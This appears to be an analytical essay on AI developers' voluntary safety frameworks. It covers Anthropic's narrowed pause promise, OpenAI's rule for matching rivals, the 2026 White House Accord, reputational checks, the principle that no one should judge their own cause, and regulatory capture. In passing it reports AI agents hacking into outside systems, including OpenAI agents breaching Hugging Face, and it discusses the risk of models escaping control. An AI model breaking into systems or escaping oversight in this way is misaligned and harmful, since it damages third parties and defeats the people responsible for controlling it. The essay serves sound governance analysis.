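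Google DeepMind's provision is narrower than it used to be. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September. The remaining provision mainly concerns protecting model weights from theft, though the company also writes that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. This is especially true of weight security, because a thief who wants a capable model can steal whichever one is least protected.

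Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under every earlier version of its policy, the company had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for narrowing that promise. First, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, it had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would move governments to act, but they had acted slowly. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need later might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help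 from national security agencies.

The last of these is the best reason for changing the promise. A company that promises the impossible will eventually have to stop, break the promise or quietly redefine its terms. Anthropic wrote that it could have made the higher levels easy to meet but had chosen to admit the problem openly, which is to its credit. The ambiguous tests are a weaker reason, because a company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold could wait. Anthropic says it had applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution.

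Version 3.0 still promises a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In practice, "highly capable" means crossing the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic judged that even Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

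Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation between these two, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves it free to do the right thing but doesn't commit it to anything.

The two companies also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI must confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker before it may lower its own, so its safeguards stay in place if it cannot find out. Anthropic has to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits in the policy that it will often lack that information. OpenAI's wording is safer on this point, though Anthropic's promise is a larger concession because it concerns whether to build at all.

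### When matching a rival adds no risk

Williams and colleagues studied the permission to weaken safeguards. Companies defend it in terms of marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to some baseline. A dangerous model adds a lot of risk compared with a world where no such model exists, but it may add almost nothing if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one.

To use this reasoning, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. It could be wrong about any of these. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Safeguards are also hard to compare, because companies keep some of them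 secret and can reach the same result by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that a company may overrate its own protections and underrate a competitor's, especially when doing so would save it money.

Even with perfect information, total misuse stays the same only if attackers know that the rival's model is available and will help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases but not all, and they doubt that the last condition usually holds, because two models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

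The case for matching a rival's carelessness is weaker still for harms that don't involve an attacker, because the rival's carelessness is no reason to think one's own is harmless. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, more people get hurt when a second popular chatbot starts doing the same, because each company's users are exposed to its own model. Loss of control is similar. If each of two badly controlled models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double, not counting anything they might do together.

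Williams and colleagues observe that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly ask a regulator to let it lower its safety standards on the grounds that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

 

They mention a partial exception in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so a regulator can count them and limit how far this reasoning is applied.

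### Two developers who both keep the rule

An honest mistake can spread between developers. Suppose developers A and B each receive 1,000 misuse attempts a month and block 90% of them, so at the start 100 get through at each company, or 200 in total. Each has a rule that lets it weaken its safeguards to match a rival's.

A then tests B's model and wrongly concludes that B blocks only 80%. A lowers its own safeguards to 80%, so 200 attempts now get through at A and the total rises to 300. B tests A's model, correctly finds that A blocks 80%, and lowers its own safeguards to match. The total is now 400, twice what it was at the start, although neither company broke its rule and only one made a mistake. A could then test B again and find that B does block 80%, which would seem to confirm A's first result.

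The result depends only partly on what attackers do. If they always move to the weaker model, all 2,000 attempts go to A as soon as it drops to 80%, and 400 get through. B's decision to follow then adds nothing, as the defence of matching predicts. But the total has still doubled, because A matched a weakness that did not exist.

OpenAI's clause would not allow this exact sequence, because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival. Suppose both companies adopt that condition and each drops to the lowest whole percentage it allows. A believes B blocks 80% and goes to 81%. B sees this and goes to 82%. If attackers don't switch companies, 370 attempts get through, an increase of 85%. If A then assesses B correctly, it finds that B is more protective and has to raise its own safeguards again. If A still underestimates B by ten points, it drops to 73%, B follows to 74%, and both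 keep dropping while each believes it is the safer company.

OpenAI's requirement to announce any change and share the supporting information is therefore more important than it looks, because B could reply in public that it blocks 90%, and A would have to reconsider before B had any reason to change its own safeguards. This works only if outsiders can trust B's figure. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. A company that doesn't know this could hardly claim to have rigorously confirmed that a rival's safeguards were worse.

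Standards can also fall more slowly, without anyone making a mistake. If ten developers each relax their standards a little, and each correctly judges that its own change adds very little risk, together they may still cause a large increase in risk that no single company had to justify.

### Who is the careful one?

Both arguments are about responsible developers, and every developer can call itself responsible. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Around the same time Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its own report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Yet OpenAI could cite its slowdown as proof of care, and Anthropic could cite the safeguards that it said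 made a pause unnecessary. If each also thinks the other is less careful, both have a reason to carry on, and the argument from comparison drives the race it was supposed to make safer.

The best reply is that nobody has to take a developer's word that it is responsible, because careful developers leave evidence. They publish test results with and without safeguards, limit their exemptions to work that needs them, and name the rival and the evidence before they relax any rule. Most importantly, they sometimes give up something valuable when their tests go badly. This is harder for a careless company to imitate than the language of a safety framework, so OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of care than anything it could say about its values. Defenders of discretion can add that a voluntary ban on self-exemption would restrain only the companies willing to honour it, which are probably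 not the most worrying ones.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks the word "responsible" is empty, but a weaker one to someone who wants one binding law for every developer, since that law would also restrain the careless. It also depends on evidence that others can check, and much of the evidence still comes from the developers. OpenAI has published figures on how well its successive models predict text, as a first step towards a shared measure of progress, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Anthropic wrote, in the policy that narrowed its promise to pause, that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

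## The case for voluntary rules backed by publicity

Some people favor keeping safety rules voluntary but don't rely on developers' good motives. They argue that a company that cares only about its reputation will behave much like one that cares about safety, as long as it publishes its promises and test results and outsiders can see what it does.

Company leaders have made a version of this argument. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said they wanted to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

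### Why a promise might work better than a law

Ashootosh Chand of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat told Business Standard that developers are often in the best position to understand what their models can do and how they might fail. If a legislature had written Anthropic's quick biology tests into a statute in 2024, those tests would now measure very little, because the company's models pass most of them. But Chand also saw a tension in companies certifying the safety of what they hope to sell. A regulator can also require a company to share what it knows. Developers' knowledge is therefore a better reason to let them help draft the rules than to let them judge their own compliance.

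Promises are also quicker to revise than laws. The first White House commitments, in July 2023, applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as examples of those existing models. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore have released its best model yet without the promise applying to it. When more companies signed in September, the new text covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best one. That change took two months, and Congress rarely amends a statute that quickly. But if a company keeps its most advanced model for internal use, the new promise, read literally, doesn't cover the weaker models it sells.

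Voluntary promises can cover companies in different countries and remain in place when governments change. No single legislature governs Samsung in South Korea, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, but all three signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the 2023 commitments remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked. This counts only slightly in their favour, because a new government has little reason to cancel promises that companies can ignore without penalty.

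A published rule also gives staff, customers and journalists something to cite. Wang and colleagues turned the White House text into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the companies' own words, and looked for public evidence on every one. They couldn't have done this with a company that had made no promises or had made them only in private. Newsday (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Three months later, a coalition of advocates was still asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders have no text to compare with what developers do.

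Finally, lawmakers can write voluntary practices into later law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action," and the administration later said that its executive order had built on them. Developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California required large developers to follow theirs. Law also influences voluntary practice. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI described its safety procedures in the terms of California's AI law.

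But voluntary promises can also delay a law by making it look unnecessary. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Since then, states have passed laws, but the federal government responded to the 2026 security breaches with another voluntary agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that contains many of the same principles.

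### Three sets of promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to:

- test models for dangerous capabilities, with outside experts taking part
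- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research harms to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies promised the tests and reports only for significant public releases. A model that stayed inside the company therefore did not have to be tested or reported on, though its weights still had to be protected. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies also did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking this promise.

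The Seoul commitments of May 2024 covered more of the companies' internal work. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also agreed to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If they could not keep a model's risk below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it.

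This is a much stronger promise than any in the 2023 text, but each company sets its own threshold. It can base this on a model's capabilities, its safeguards or "other relevant risk factors", which seems to allow the comparisons with rivals that several developers have since written into their frameworks. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they keep to their frameworks. Before the French summit, OpenAI described its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

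Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord. Each company promises controls during training and deployment, including controls to stop its models hacking into other systems. It also promises to have an internal team make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them independently, and an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

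President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

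| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Seven companies, then eight more, then Apple | Sixteen companies at first, others later | Six US companies |
| What they promised | Tests and reports for major public releases; protection for unreleased weights | A published framework; no development or deployment if risk stays above the company's threshold | Controls during training and deployment, with internal and external checks |
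| Who checks | No one in particular | The company, with whatever outside help it chooses | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee |
| What follows a breach | No stated consequence | No stated consequence | The company fixes the problem |

Of the three, the Accord checks companies best, but it does less to inform the public. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. The public may therefore never read the results of the Accord's checks on internal use. It also learned little about internal use under the 2023 commitments, though it was supposed to get a report on each major release.

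The quality of that examination is also uncertain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor and that the Accord sets no single testing method. Avani Desai sees a "giant loophole" here and asks who audits the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but her question is reasonable.

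### How a broken promise becomes costly

Reputation restrains a company in three steps. The company's conduct has to leave a trace that outsiders can see. Someone has to compare that trace with what the company promised and tell others. Then customers, staff or investors have to react strongly enough that the company would rather have kept its word.

Suppose a developer can save $50 million by skipping a test it has promised to run, but would lose $1 billion in business if the public found out and customers reacted. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance customers would react if they found out. If the test is for a public release, its absence from the system card might give a 40% chance of discovery. The expected loss is then $200 million, far more than the developer would save. If the test is for a model that never leaves the company, the chance of discovery might be 4%. The expected loss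 is then $20 million, and a company that cares only about money skips the test. With these invented figures, such a company breaks its promise once the chance of discovery falls below 10%, even though the public cares just as much.

Publicity worked quickly against the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, but only after Anthropic had published the passage that readers objected to. Anthropic also disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors, which customers could not have discovered by using Claude because their filters were on. In both cases outsiders relied on the company to tell them, which is a problem for an approach that is supposed to work without trusting the company.

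The same problem affects the promise to protect unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues found less public evidence for this commitment than for any other White House commitment, but a company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. Outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that has done nothing, so a company's reputation doesn't reflect how well it protects its weights.

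Internal conduct sometimes becomes visible because it affects someone else. The public learned of OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Outsiders can also tell whether a company has kept a promise when they are the ones it was made to. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute could notice this because it was expecting the models, but no outsider is expecting results when a company promises to run a test on its own internal tools.

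Staff are usually the first to know when a company breaks its own rules. A published rule helps an employee who objects, because she can point to the company's own words. But she may risk her job, and her managers can ignore her. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report appeared on the day of the Accord, well after the harm. MLex draws a parallel with social media, where an insider's documents also set off a backlash after companies had largely regulated themselves.

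Even a well-publicised failure may do a company little financial harm. On the day of that report, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The companies may not reach these valuations, but neither seems to have expected its safety problems to frighten investors away. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could make "confident safety decisions", which suggests that the incidents did it some harm.

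A business customer that has built its products on one model has to spend money to switch, and the alternative may come from a company with similar problems. The customer's managers may also care more about whether the model writes good code than about how the developer tests it.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty on companies to fix what the testers find and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. Embedded evaluators would see more than ordinary auditors, but they would need the same tools.

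The law may provide some of the penalty that voluntary rules lack. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that advertises a safeguard and secretly switches it off could be deceiving its customers, even if it never had a legal duty to provide the safeguard. The threat of enforcement would make published promises more reliable, but it would also give lawyers a reason to advise against publishing precise ones.

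### Rewriting the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. This is most tempting when the promise begins to constrain the company, which is when outsiders need it. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause when it saw a real chance that the promise would constrain it. Anyone who had relied on the earlier version had no way to hold the company to it.

Defenders of voluntary rules reply that a company faces scrutiny when it rewrites its rules in public. The Seoul signatories accepted that their approaches might change, but promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic did this at length, so critics could compare the old text with the new, test the reasons and ask why the company had promised something it might not be able to do. A company with private rules could have dropped the same promise without facing those questions. Some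 changes are also improvements, and a company that could never revise its rules would be stuck with tests that no longer worked.

The reply is right that publication makes a change harder to hide, but it doesn't show that the consequences are serious enough to prevent a bad one. Anthropic was criticized for its change, and seven months later its prospectus described a valuation above $2 trillion. The criticism may still have hurt Anthropic, which might have done even better without the change, but whatever harm the company expected was not enough to stop it.

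Public criticism also falls unevenly on companies. A developer that makes a precise promise and later narrows it gets more criticism than one that only ever promised "robust" controls, because critics can show exactly what the first one gave up. A company that cares only about its reputation can therefore learn to promise less. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Such terms would make it harder to be vague, but a developer has little reason to accept them unless its rivals do too.

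The six companies that signed the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could adopt precise terms together. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

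## The case that no one should be judge in their own cause

Publicity can restrain a company only if outsiders learn that it has broken a promise, and they often learn this from the company itself. Some people therefore want someone outside the developer to decide whether an exemption is sound. They can hold this view without thinking the developer is dishonest. The principle is a legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "no one should be judge in their own cause."

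### From Dr Bonham to Madison

In 1606 Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge-educated doctor, began to practise in London, where the College of Physicians had the sole right to license doctors. The College's censors, four members who disciplined physicians, examined him, found him incompetent, fined him £5 and told him to stop. He carried on, so they imprisoned him. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won in 1610. In *Dr. Bonham's Case*, the chief justice, Sir Edward Coke, gave five reasons why the censors could not imprison a man merely for practising without a licence. Most concern the wording of the College's charter, but the fourth, which became famous, was that the censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" all at once. They were judges because they passed sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because they took half the fine.

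This objection would hold even if Bonham was a bad doctor. The censors had examined him and may have been right about him. The principle concerns who decides, so it does not show that a particular decision is wrong. A developer that approves its own exemption may likewise have made a sensible decision.

Bonham's case most resembles a developer judging its customers. The College ruled on people who competed with its own members, much as Anthropic does when it decides which requests count as frontier AI development. The College was not exempting itself from its own rules. John Locke addressed self-exemption directly in his *Second Treatise* (1689).

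Locke imagined people living without a government, each judging and punishing the wrongs done to him. He thought this would go badly because self-love makes people partial, and a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly condemn himself for it. People therefore set up governments to get a settled law, an impartial judge and enough power to carry out the sentence. Locke was arguing against absolute monarchy, whose defenders, he wrote, must suppose that people guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe "to be devoured by Lions". Kings are "but Men", and a king who judges his own disputes with his subjects leaves them with nobody to appeal to.

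He also answered those who would trust a good ruler. Early communities, he suggested, may have let "some one good and excellent Man" rule them with no security except his uprightness. Later rulers inherited his power without his virtue, and people felt safe only once they had given lawmaking to assemblies whose members had to obey their own laws, and in which nobody could "plead exemption". This is a serious problem for the view that responsible developers should be free to exempt themselves. Companies change their chief executives and investors, so any discretion the public grants to careful founders passes to their successors.

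Elsewhere in the treatise, Locke called it "too great a temptation to human frailty" for lawmakers to also execute the laws, because they could then exempt themselves (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Separation of Powers Day 3*).

James Madison argued in *Federalist 10* (1787) that if a man judges his own cause, "his interest would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity." Madison thought the bias certain and the corruption only likely, so on his account an honest judge would still be biased. He added that a body of men is even less fit than a single man to be judge and party at once. He had legislatures in mind, such as one full of creditors voting on a law about debts. In a company, a committee may do worse than one person because its members all share the same interest and so don't notice it.

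### Rules that bind their author

Locke wanted governments to rule by standing laws that everyone could know in advance, with one rule "for the Favourite at Court, and the Country Man at Plough". Such a rule constrains the people who write it. A member of parliament who wants a loophole in a tax law has to give it to everyone in the same position, including people she would rather see pay. A developer's usage policy does not restrict the developer's own research. If the Claude Fable 5 limit had needed to apply to everyone who uses a frontier model to build another, Anthropic's own researchers would have lost the help too, and Anthropic would probably have written a narrower limit.

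The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a related argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He told the story of a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. At first Rex decides each dispute as it comes, without general rules. By the end he has published a decent code, but his judgments ignore it. Fuller concluded that a legal system needs general rules and what he called congruence, meaning that officials follow the rules they have announced. In his view, a ruler who fails completely at either has not made law at all. Fuller thought citizens obey on the understanding that the government will apply the rules it announced.

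Companies can fail in the ways Fuller described, although he was writing about governments and a voluntary safety framework is not law. Anthropic's apparently accidental failure to run its biological-weapons filters on contractors' traffic was a lapse in congruence.

Exceptions are a particular problem when the author of the rule controls them. Suppose a landlord promises not to enter a tenant's flat except in case of fire, flood or a gas leak. If he enters when none of these has happened, the tenant knows that he has broken his promise, and so would a court. But if he promises not to enter "unless necessary" and decides for himself what is necessary, the tenant learns only that he will enter when he thinks he should, which she could have guessed without the promise.

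Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises do not cover is close to the landlord's second promise. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a government deciding whether to legislate, can't base its plans on that statement. OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards to match a rival are more like the first promise, since they specify what must be true. But OpenAI also decides whether the conditions are met, so readers still depend on its judgement.

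Judging one's own case is a problem even for the honest. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, a blog essay, considers a president who ends an investigation into himself because he believes he is innocent. He may be deluding himself. Even if he is innocent, he can't persuade anyone who doubted him, because he has closed the inquiry that could have cleared him. Similarly, when a careful developer approves its own exemptions, outsiders can't tell its good exemptions from a careless company's bad ones, so it loses credit that an outside judge could have given it.

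### Vermeule's objection

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule calls the maxim a misleading half-truth that lawyers repeat far too easily. He accepts that impartiality is valuable, and he quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that a judge who stands to profit from one side's victory has taken a bribe and that "no man can be obliged to trust him". But American government constantly departs from the maxim. Legislators set their own pay and often draw the boundaries of their own districts. Federal judges rule on motions asking them to step aside for bias. Many agencies investigate a business, prosecute it and decide the case, all under rules they wrote themselves. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld a state medical board that could investigate doctors, have charges brought against them and suspend their licences, which is close to what Coke had objected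 to.

Vermeule argues that sometimes nobody impartial is available to decide. Someone must have the last word, and whoever has it decides the limits of their own power. If courts can strike down laws, they judge how far their own authority reaches, and if they can't, the legislature judges how far its own does.

In other cases an impartial judge is available but costs too much. Local tennis tournaments let players call their own lines in the early rounds because umpires are expensive. Excluding interested parties can also mean losing expertise, since the people who know most about a question often have a stake in it. The framers of the US Constitution let Congress set its own pay partly to protect its independence from the states. "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid," Alexander Hamilton told them. An impartial body may also be too slow. A president can pardon traitors, even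 though he might be in league with them, and Hamilton defended this because a well-timed offer of pardon might end a rebellion before a legislature could meet.

Vermeule therefore wants institutional designers to ask whether self-judgement is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. He suggests counting existing checks, because each new one usually adds less than the last, and looking for a reasonable mixture of impartiality and other goods. He also recommends looking for substitute protections. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, so a bare majority can't purge its opponents.

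He is right that the maxim alone settles nothing. It would be silly to invoke it against an engineer who runs a helpful-only model on an isolated machine for an afternoon. But most of his examples involve bodies that answer to someone, and frontier developers answer to fewer people. Voters can remove legislators who overpay themselves, and a higher court can review a trial judge who refuses to step aside.

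### The test applied to AI developers

Developers can usually avoid judging themselves, because there are evaluators who don't sell the model. None is perfectly neutral. A government may want its own country's companies to win, and an auditor wants its client to hire it again. Hamilton's remark about pay applies to the auditors that companies will hire under the White House Accord. *From Each Individual as Judge, Jury and Executioner to Each Nation*, a blog post on Locke, makes the same complaint about companies that force customers into arbitration and hire the arbitrators. Still, an auditor that leans towards its client is probably less biased than the client.

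Vermeule's advice to count existing checks supports outside review of AI developers' exemptions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer judging alone would wrongly approve 20 exemptions a year, and that each reviewer catches half the mistakes that reach them. The first reviewer stops 10, the second 5 and the third 2 or 3, while each adds the same delay. Someone who already answers to several reviewers therefore gains little from another. A frontier developer often has no outside reviewer with the power to refuse an exemption, so adding the first one would help the most.

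Expertise is the best reason for letting developers judge themselves. Their staff know the models and can tell when an older test no longer measures anything. But people can contribute knowledge without making the final decision, as expert witnesses do in court. A developer could run the tests, propose the exemption and argue for it, while an evaluator with similar access decided. Outsiders may also notice what insiders miss, as David Rein of METR did at Anthropic. Vermeule could reply that some knowledge is hard to write down, an argument also used to defend letting legislators draw their own districts. That would be a fair point, and a reason to have evaluators work inside the company instead of sending them documents.

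Developers need to act fastest when something has gone wrong. If a model starts attacking another company's servers, staff have to stop it within minutes, and nobody objects to a developer tightening its safeguards alone. Permission to loosen safeguards can usually wait. If a team needs the same permission every week, an outsider could approve a whole class of tests in advance, such as hacking tests on isolated machines with full logging, and read the logs afterwards. A company rewriting its safety framework has even less need to act quickly.

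A developer's independence from officials is harder to replace. An official who had to approve every internal experiment could delay one to punish the company for an unrelated quarrel. Clear limits on the official's discretion and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, as they do for other licensed businesses. A team may also look less hard for bad results if it knows an outsider will read them, and Vermeule is right that people with a stake in a question often put more energy into it. Protecting companies that report their own failures would reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it.

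By this reasoning, self-judgement is easiest to defend for small, reversible tests that can't affect anyone else. It is much harder to defend when a company narrows a published promise, or lowers its safeguards because it thinks a rival's are worse. In those cases, the company has a great deal to gain, the decision can wait, and an outsider could examine the same evidence.

### Outside judges or outside rules

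People who apply the principle to AI disagree about how much control developers should give up. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, is mainly worried about evidence. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters in Washington in September 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought the evaluations companies publish before releasing a model might not represent how they had been using it themselves. Chan is hardly hostile to the companies, having published a paper a day earlier with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Giving outsiders good access to the evidence could address much of his concern, even if developers kept writing their own rules.

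In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared a model that escapes during internal use to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. He was talking about harm to bystanders, not about who should judge, but his comparison supports a premise the principle needs, that a test is no longer only the developer's business if it can hurt strangers. Adler also co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit outside the large developers that develops standards for controlling AI.

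Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said in the same article that state laws make companies publish more about their safety practices, but "there's nothing requiring those safety practices to meet any minimum bar for quality". Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is good.

A developer's plan might commit it to testing internal models "where appropriate". Suppose it then tests one model in ten and decides that testing the other nine isn't appropriate. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its plan would have to pass it. The maxim is satisfied because someone else judged the developer, but the developer had already ensured it would pass by the way it wrote the plan.

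Max Tegmark has complained that the companies should have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This suggests a position in between, in which the companies would have supplied much of the text but could not have changed it when it became inconvenient. Anthropic itself has suggested that third parties should decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. That also goes further than an audit of compliance, because a third party could reject a weak plan even if the company had followed it perfectly.

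Rules written entirely by outsiders would stop developers from drafting their own loopholes. But the outsiders would need expert advice, and many of the experts work for the developers. The College of Physicians got its powers from outsiders, through a royal charter that Parliament later confirmed, yet its censors still claimed the right to fine a competitor and keep half the money.

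## The case that safety rules protect the companies that write them

Some critics of the leading AI developers think safety rules can put competitors at a disadvantage, as the College of Physicians' licensing power did. They say the rules these companies urge on governments would cost smaller rivals more than they would cost the companies themselves. An independent regulator would not solve this problem, because it could apply such a rule fairly and still drive small firms out.

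### Who makes the charge

Max von Thun directs Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. He accepts that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable because they spend huge sums and lack "huge moats", or lasting advantages over competitors. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are cheaper and trail the best closed American models by just over four months, according to a Mozilla estimate in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Von Thun fears that governments will respond to safety warnings by letting the leading companies form a "safety cartel".

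In June 2026 a US export control forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all its customers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian competitor Cohere, argued in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (2026) that this showed how much countries depend on a handful of companies. He does not want those companies to write the rules too.

The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, a failing grade for safety. Mistral replied that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It would rather customers add the controls they need and outsiders examine the models. Mistral had not answered the institute's survey.

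In 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*.

Dean Ball, who saw the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 as support for the monopoly charge, only partly belongs to this camp. He opposes most AI regulation and told 80,000 Hours, which interviews researchers and policy analysts, that his big concern was locking society into a bad arrangement. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. About a week after his comment on Fable 5, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI (Page 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*).

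Cohere and Mistral also have products to sell and would gain from lighter rules. Commercial interest doesn't refute either their argument or Anthropic's warnings.

### Why a fair rule can favour a large firm

Some compliance costs are nearly the same whatever a company's size. A company needs lawyers, engineers and paperwork for an audit even if it has few customers. But legal liability for harm tends to grow with the number of people who use the product. The invented figures below compare a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and one with $40 million.

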